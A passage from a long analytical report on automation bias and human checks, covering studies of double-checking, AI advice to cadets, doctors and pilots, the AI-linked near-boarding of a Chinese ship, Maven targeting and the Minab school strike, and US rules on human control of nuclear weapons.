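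Primed checks had no detectable benefit over a single nurse's check. For doses that required double-checking, the best estimate was an 11 percent reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase. When nurses double-checked without having to, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work.

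*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the published studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Independent checking is difficult on busy wards. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant completed one of the seven double-check items.

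A small benefit can still be worthwhile if errors are serious enough. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. In the children's hospital, double-checking 1,000 doses took about 107 hours. These figures suggest roughly 120 hours of checking for each error prevented, though the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way. That is a lot of time for a hospital to spend preventing one minor mistake, but an air force would willingly spend it to avoid loading a nuclear warhead by accident.

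In the common-cause formula, priming raises b, the share of errors that affect both people, while loafing raises p, each person's own error rate. Individual feedback should reduce loafing, but the first person's answer can still mislead a conscientious second person, so priming needs a different remedy.

### Aircraft, civilians and cadets

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked people to make a military judgement. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong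 at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

They changed it 23 percent of the time. Among people advised by the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but people's background in AI explained very little of the variation in their choices.

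Changing an answer also does not necessarily show bias. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A better test of automation bias would use people who can do the task.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer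 when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to civilians.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be responsible. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The comparison adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit and had not yet served as officers.

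Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases. This probably exaggerates their distrust. The cases seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, because their number is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

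### Advice from chatbots

The advice in those surveys was a single word, "friend" or "enemy". Current AI systems write explanations, which may be more persuasive. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted the wrong answers 80 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*.

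PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people given faulty advice by the chatbot solved only about 31 percent of the puzzles, and that access to the chatbot made people more confident even when it was wrong. People who enjoyed thinking hard, or were good at unfamiliar problems, rejected more of the bad advice. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The puzzles had no serious consequences, so some participants may have wanted only to finish quickly.

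AI advice can lead people into error even when it is not deliberately wrong. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but all but one of the models led people to replace an appreciable number of right answers with wrong ones. Some participants changed their minds because the analysis emphasised a striking detail, or made one bad outcome so vivid that it seemed too dangerous to overlook. A warning officer would be especially vulnerable to the second effect, because a missed nuclear attack is such a vivid danger.

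Expertise helps, but not enough to rely on. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent consulted it, and those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice had none. The trial ran in Pakistan in mid-2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends on how physicians treat bad advice, not how often the model gives it. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

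The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the effect of experience more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The first ten suggestions were all right, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the later ones.

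*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that having an AI explain its advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to the AI more when an answer is harder to verify.

As AI gets more accurate, its users will have fewer errors to catch and may become worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still be safer overall. Suppose that one AI system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and officers catch half of its errors, while another is wrong in 1 percent and they catch a fifth. In 1,000 cases, 50 errors get through with the first system and eight with the second. But officers using the second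 system catch only two of its ten errors, so a government would be wrong to count on them as a strong second safeguard.

### What airline pilots forgot

A manual fallback depends on what people can still do when the machine is not working. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew some stretches with full automation and others with parts of it switched off. A co-pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

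The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. Flying by hand from the basic instruments, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments while arriving at an airport, although just two of the 16 ever practised flying that way. They had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the aircraft's position and the next step of the route:

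| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Following the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

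Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to operate the radio equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but fewer investigated it properly. When an altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 did not check the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced a similar problem.

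The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with full automation, but only 7 percent when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Manual work may therefore keep people attentive as well as practised, although the study can't show whether daydreaming had weakened the pilots' skills or weaker pilots daydreamed more.

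This was a small study with no comparison group of similar pilots who had always navigated by hand, so some of the errors may reflect a hard task rather than lost skill. But the errors fit the results of an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees' physical control of the aircraft had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

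The newer experiments on AI advice record mistakes that people make while bad advice is in front of them, and those mistakes could stop once the advice is removed. To measure loss of skill instead, researchers would have to let one group of analysts use AI for several months while another group worked without it, then test both groups without it. The pilots' results suggest that such a test should focus on judgement. An analyst who has relied on summaries for a year will still know how to open the original reports, but may be slower to notice that two of them come from the same source.

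### Designing the check

Two people are most useful when each reaches a conclusion before seeing the other's. In a warning centre, officers working from different sensors could each record a judgement before they talked or opened an AI summary. The aircraft surveys can't show how much this helps, because everyone in them committed to an answer first. It would be easy to test in an exercise by giving half the officers the summary at the start and the other half the same summary after they had written down a judgement.

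Each person also needs to know that someone will measure their individual work. On a training rig, an instructor could leave a circuit card slightly out of its slot, as in the 2010 Minuteman incident, and record which member of the maintenance team noticed. Trainers could also plant errors in AI summaries, but only in exercises, because test data once reached live displays at NORAD and caused a false alarm. They should explain automation bias with examples, which Skitka found worked better than an order to verify. The planted errors should include omissions, because the same training did not help people catch those.

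A second person tends to repeat the first person's error when both read the same screen, when one tells the other the answer, or when the second has more pressing work. Adding a third person would then mainly give everyone another colleague to rely on. It would be better to have that person get information from a separate source, for example by telephoning a radar station.

The experiments give only a rough guide to how often people should practise with a manual fallback. Physical skills such as tuning a radio or flying by hand seem to last for many months once learned well. The ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose faults can fade within four months, so monthly practice seems a sensible starting point for those skills. If the chance of failing at such a task is 5 percent just after practice and rises steadily to 25 percent over four months, the average chance of failure is 15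 percent with practice every four months and 7.5 percent with monthly practice. A test just after practice would show 5 percent on either schedule, so commanders should test people just before their next practice is due.

The content of the practice also matters. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's tests than those who did not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Exercises should therefore vary the fault and sometimes include one that nobody has seen before. This need not be expensive, since Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain this kind of skill.

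### From students to missile crews

Missile crews should be more careful than the students in these experiments, because the Air Force screens and tests them and a serious mistake can end a career. The open blast doors and shared exam answers show that these pressures do not always work. The students had also only just become partners. Two officers who have spent many shifts together might check each other less because they trust each other more, or might find it easier to speak up.

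The evidence from nurses is more useful for understanding routine work, because they were treating real patients under time pressure. It probably applies well to weapons maintenance and to handovers like the ones at Minot, where people repeat the same check so often that it becomes a formality. It is less relevant to a launch order, which would get a crew's full attention.

The airline pilots in Casner's study are the closest match for manual skill, but they had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, while a launch officer has never launched a missile in war. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes in a review of research on skill retention that some military tasks may never arise for real in anyone's career. This lack of real use should make the skill fade faster. But a launch follows a fixed checklist that crews rehearse in a simulator every month, while a pilot with failed instruments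 has to work out what is happening. A warning officer's job is more like that pilot's, so Casner's results are more worrying for warning officers than for launch crews.

Of the people tested, the West Point cadets most resemble intelligence analysts, but their results may understate the problem. The cadets could check the AI's answer in a few seconds by looking at the shape of a wing. An analyst might need a day to check an AI summary of 200 reports, and people defer more to AI when checking is hard. Analysts have more expertise than the cadets and usually more time, which should help if their superiors let them use it.

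All of these groups also faced errors far more often than a warning officer would. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, whereas a serious false warning of nuclear attack may come once in several years. Officers would probably be less attentive when errors are that rare. The armed forces could test this by planting one or two errors a year in crews' regular simulator sessions, without telling them which ones, and recording how many each person catches.

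## AI in military intelligence and targeting

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst accepted a chatbot's wrong answer about a Chinese ship, and US forces came close to boarding it. Students and doctors made the same kind of mistake in the experiments on automation bias.

### The Chinese ship

CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A fuller summary, Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), gives this sequence:

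1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the standard form of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
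4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off.

This account rests entirely on sources CNN did not name. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a news agency, according to The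 Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The outline of the story is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim about a war is one person's judgement. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Three senators later asked for an investigation, but their letter cites public reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

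There were several points at which a person could have caught the error:

| Point | Possible manual check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | Analyst compares it with the manifest and intercepts | Failed; the analyst did not notice the error |
| Writing the report | Analyst sets out the evidence in writing | Weakened; AI did the formatting |
| Circulation | Supervisor or second analyst reviews the report | Unknown; if anyone did, they missed the error |
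| Planning | Commanders ask what the claim rests on | Failed at first; they treated the report as accurate |
| Just before the operation | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | Worked |
| Boarding | Sailors or soldiers look at the cargo | Not reached, and boarding was itself the danger |

The second use of AI changed only the format, but commanders are used to trusting reports in that format because an analyst who writes one by hand normally has to gather and arrange the evidence first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar form apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Because the commanders all had the same false input, consulting more of them would have added little protection. The airmen at Minot had the same problem with their mislabelled missiles.

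Nobody has publicly explained why officials looked deeper when they did. If a rule requires someone to examine the evidence before any boarding, the same safeguard should work next time, but it might not if one officer just happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If a last-minute review caught four in five such errors, officials would act on about one false report for every four near-misses they knew about, possibly without ever finding out.

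An analyst could have made this mistake without AI, and the mistaken reports during the Suez crisis of 1956 were also produced without it. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

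The case for a manual check is still unusually strong here, because a cargo ship is slow. An extra two hours to read the manifest would probably not have let it escape, and would have done far less harm than mistakenly boarding a nuclear-armed state's ship. The added chance of failing to act on a valid order (u in the break-even condition) would have been close to zero.

### What Maven does

Much of the US military now plans its strikes on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first used AI to classify objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that the project's leader then pushed for a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, and that this was controversial within the team.

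Maven's computer-vision programs search images and video for vehicles, people and equipment. The platform combines their results with radar data, satellite data and intelligence reports, and helps staff turn these into proposed targets. Maven is a decision-support system in the sense that, according to Pentagon officials, it does not select or remove targets by itself and commanders decide on strikes.

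The military used Maven on a large scale against Iran. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day. Maven's users increased from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a more permanent place in the budget.

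Foreign Policy In Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that an algorithm found the target, or only that a planner looked at it on Maven's map. No official has published how many strikes fall into each category, so it is not possible to say how much of the targeting was automated.

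Speed also changes how many mistakes a given error rate produces. If one target in 1,000 were really a civilian building, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include 13 such buildings. If AI halved the error rate but let commanders strike three times as many targets, the number of mistakes would rise by half. If commanders would eventually have struck the same targets anyway, halving the error rate would halve the number of mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. By July, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

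### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children, and other totals run as high as 175, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

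The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November. What the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists:

- Military databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, after it had become a school. This was Bloomberg's finding, which The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises.
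- Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note about the site and that its systems did not share data with one another. The Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Officials involved in the inquiry also blamed old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, in Bloomberg's account as Erfan relays it. Erfan's title makes AI the culprit, but the findings list it as one of several causes.

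The role of AI is disputed, partly because people are talking about different steps in targeting. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not choose targets independently. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not claim inside knowledge. All three statements could be true, since Maven could have taken the site from an outdated database and recommended it, and a commander could have approved it.

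Removing Maven would not have corrected the database. A planner working by hand from the same entry would have seen the same Revolutionary Guard facility. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors if it only copied what the military already did.

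A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph. Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Those hours protected civilians only if analysts spent some of them looking for signs that the database was wrong, and the published accounts do not establish that they did. The number of targets struck on the first day is also weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each. Planners can prepare a list months in advance, and if they did so here, they had time to check whether the buildings on it were still in military use.

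The analyst's note is the most telling detail because it suggests that someone in the military had noticed the school, but the information didn't reach the people planning the strike. Better connections between databases could have solved that, which is an argument for more automation. A rule requiring planners to telephone the analyst responsible for a site before adding it to a first-day list could also have worked, though it would have required many calls.

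### More AI after Minab

The US military mainly chose more automation. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting in September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

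An additional automated check can correct errors in an automated process if it uses different information. A program that only reread the old database would repeat the old error, but one that compared the entry with this month's satellite images, or with a public map that marks the building as a school, could find the contradiction, and it could do this every night. If a person needed half an hour to check each of 13,000 targets, a single round would take more than 800 eight-hour shifts, and some entries would be out of date again by the end.

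This approach has two weaknesses. One is that people may stop looking at targets the software has not flagged, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid failed to announce. The other is false alarms. Suppose that 13 of 13,000 targets are civilian buildings, and the software flags 12 of them along with 5 percent of the legitimate targets. Analysts would then receive about 660 flags, of which only one in 55 would be right. Under pressure, analysts might begin to dismiss the flags, like the weapon operators in GAO's tests who ignored an alarm that was always red.

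A manual rule could help with the false alarms by keeping a flagged target off the list until a named person had looked at new evidence and recorded a reason for restoring it. Dismissing a flag would then take some effort. At half an hour each, 660 flags would take about 40 shifts, which is reasonable for a large headquarters. The software would do the searching, so people could spend their time on the doubtful cases.

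Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school but nobody changes the original entry, other systems that use the same database will still have the error. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they were still worried that old intelligence could cause deadly mistakes. The military has not published any test of the changes. A simple test would be to give the revised system a list of old database entries, including some for buildings that have since become schools or clinics, and count how many it flags.

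### Early Maven in Somalia

The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians is Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, which examines the war in Somalia. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published it in November 2026, and it also appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's reporting, American special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate.

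The second finding is more useful because supporters of military AI often say that it will spare civilians, and a record in which harm rose does not support that claim. But the record does not show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and American forces then carried out more of them.

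The total number of strikes that harm civilians can mislead about whether Maven made strikes safer. In an invented example, the military carries out 30 strikes in the year before Maven and 60 in the year after, and one in ten harms civilians in the first year. If that rate stayed the same, the number of harmful strikes would double from three to six. If Maven lowered the rate to one in 12, there would still be five harmful strikes in the second year, more than before even though each strike was less likely to harm civilians. The total could also fall because there were fewer strikes, even if each one had become more dangerous.

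Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven to compare them with other strikes in the same months and under the same rules, but the number of Maven-aided strikes is classified. Iraq and Syria can't easily serve as a comparison either, because Maven reached those wars in the same month it reached Somalia. The Pentagon could do this analysis with its own records, and an inspector general could check it without publishing the details of any strike.

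Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

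If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people mistakenly judged it to be hostile during a raid. A test of how accurately Maven detects vehicles would have counted the detection as a success.

### The evidence for speed

The military's evidence is strongest on speed. Although AI's exact share of the work is unclear, few people doubt that software can search video and sort reports faster than analysts can. Managing 13,000 targets in 38 days would have been very hard on paper. Stanley said that operators also keep changing how they work with Maven to improve it. The number of Maven users has doubled, which suggests that many of them find it useful, although a war and an order from the Pentagon's leaders would have increased the number anyway.

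Speed can also reduce some errors. A target list that staff can update in an hour is less likely to be out of date than one that takes them a week. Barisha shows that AI can notice things that busy people miss, and a missed vehicle could have been carrying fighters towards American troops. Officials also told CNN that the United States must not fall behind China's forces in case it has to fight them. Someone who expects such a war will accept more false actions to avoid being too slow.

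Nearly all the figures that officials give measure output, though. Harper's report of the September conference at which Stanley spoke contains no error rate and no comparison between Maven and the process it replaced. In May, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported that some senior officers were more cautious.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The Pentagon could give two teams the same 200 old cases, in which investigators later established what each building was, and let only one team use Maven. It could then publish how long each team took, how many legitimate targets it missed and how many civilian buildings it chose as targets. If the Maven team were faster and made fewer mistakes of both kinds, the case for removing Maven from targeting would be very weak.

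### What a human decision leaves out

As far as anyone knows, people made the final decisions in all of these cases. Commanders decided to intercept the ship, and a commander at Barisha ordered the attack. If Petraeus is right, someone approved the strike on Minab too. Each case would have satisfied a rule that a human must decide, as well as American and Chinese leaders' statements about human control.

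Such a rule covers one step near the end of the process. Before a commander sees a target, software may have picked it out of an image, matched it with a database entry, ranked it above others and written its description. The commander then decides whether to strike "a Revolutionary Guard facility", and may decide sensibly given that description. To check whether the description is correct, the commander would need access to its sources and time to review them. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence on each target.

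Final approval can also become a formality. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. An approver who accepts every recommendation lets all those errors through, and the official record still shows a human decision for each one.

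Nuclear warning systems would have the same weakness if AI filtered the sensor data and drafted the president's options. The human step that most needs protecting may therefore come earlier, when someone still has the raw data and enough time to doubt it.

### Three remedies

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and Minab, and to find out whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter, reported in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), says that strong professional standards should ensure that no circulated intelligence contains errors generated by AI. No standard can guarantee that, just as none can guarantee reports free of human error. But current practice could be improved, since CNN found that different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures,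 with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

Commanders could remove AI from a particular step, require analysts to label claims that came from AI, or require someone to check those claims against the original sources. The two incidents give an idea of what each would achieve:

| Remedy | Chinese ship | Minab | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove AI from a step | Prevents the chatbot's error if analysts identify cargo themselves | Leaves the outdated database entry in place | Slower work; people may miss what AI would find |
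| Label AI-derived claims | Could prompt questions before aircraft take off | Little help unless the label also gives the age of the data | Readers stop noticing labels that are everywhere |
| Check original sources | Would probably have caught the error | Helps if the checker looks beyond the database | Takes time and trained staff |

Removing AI is the purest form of de-automation, and its value depends on which step the AI is removed from. A ban on using AI to format reports would have left the false finding intact, but the analyst would have had to write out the evidence and might have noticed that it was missing. This would add perhaps an hour of work per report. A ban on using AI to search for suspicious cargo would have a much larger downside, because analysts can't read every manifest. The military would make fewer false accusations but would probably also miss more real shipments.

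Labels are easy to add, and the ship incident suggests that they would have some value. Officials did not learn that the analyst had used AI until they examined the report, when aircraft were already in the air. With a label on the first page, they would have known earlier. Each claim should have its own label, since "this report was prepared with AI" could mean that software corrected the spelling. A useful label would identify the claim, its sources, their dates and the person who had verified it, or state that nobody had. Labels alone are unlikely to be enough. The "Verify" prompts that Skitka and colleagues tried made no significant difference, and readers will soon learn very little from a label that appears on nearly every report.

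Of these remedies, only checking the sources tests whether the claim is true. The second person should receive the manifest and the intercepts, but not the chatbot's answer, and work out what the cargo is. Otherwise the check would be "primed", like most of those in the children's hospital. Officials did something similar at the last moment, and it worked. For a building, the checker needs evidence from outside the database, such as a recent image. The checker also needs clearance to see the originals, which could be hard to arrange when they include secret intercepts.

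The workload is manageable if the rule applies only to claims that would set off an operation. Suppose that one in 500 such claims is false, that a check takes three hours, and that it catches four out of five false ones. The military would then spend about 1,900 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year, for each false operation it prevented. That is a small burden compared with the harm of mistakenly boarding a Chinese ship or bombing a school. If the military applied the same rule to every routine summary, most of the effort would be wasted, and the checkers would probably become careless.

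A source check therefore seems the best of the three for decisions to use force, with labels to show the checker where to look. Removing AI makes more sense where nobody could check its output in time, or where there is too much original data for a person to review. The check also needs people assigned to do it, because a rule that requires a second analyst achieves nothing if the post is empty. According to Bloomberg's sources, staffing cuts were one of the causes of the strike on Minab.

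## Rules and arguments about what to keep manual

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises cover only the last steps, when a leader decides and crews launch. In the Chinese-ship incident, the error occurred well before those steps.

### American policy and law

The broadest American commitment, made in 2022, is to involve a person in every step critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, including the steps that inform it. The commitment is executive policy, so a later president can change it.

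Congress put a narrower promise into law in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. President Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise the functioning of nuclear weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording protects how the president's decisions are carried out but does not mention how the president reaches them. The same section supports the use of AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning.

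Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". That was surely the intention, but the section states a policy and sets no test, reporting duty or penalty.

The next year's act, signed in December 2025, ordered a framework for assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems and a committee to plan for more advanced ones, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Neither Kraus's survey of the act's AI provisions nor the list of nuclear provisions in FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* includes a new limit on AI in nuclear launch.

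In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule, which would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rule would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that in a separate bill. In July the House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the committee's text in mid-October, so the ban was not yet law.

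The committee's text also has rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses. This comes close to requiring a manual fallback by law. But none of the requirements the Arms Control Association lists would make crews practise with the manual controls, which may be of little use without practice. The text also relies on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to check the systems, in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

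### Promises between governments

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step, with much work still to do. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. This is a serious gap because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and inherited a partly automated launch system.

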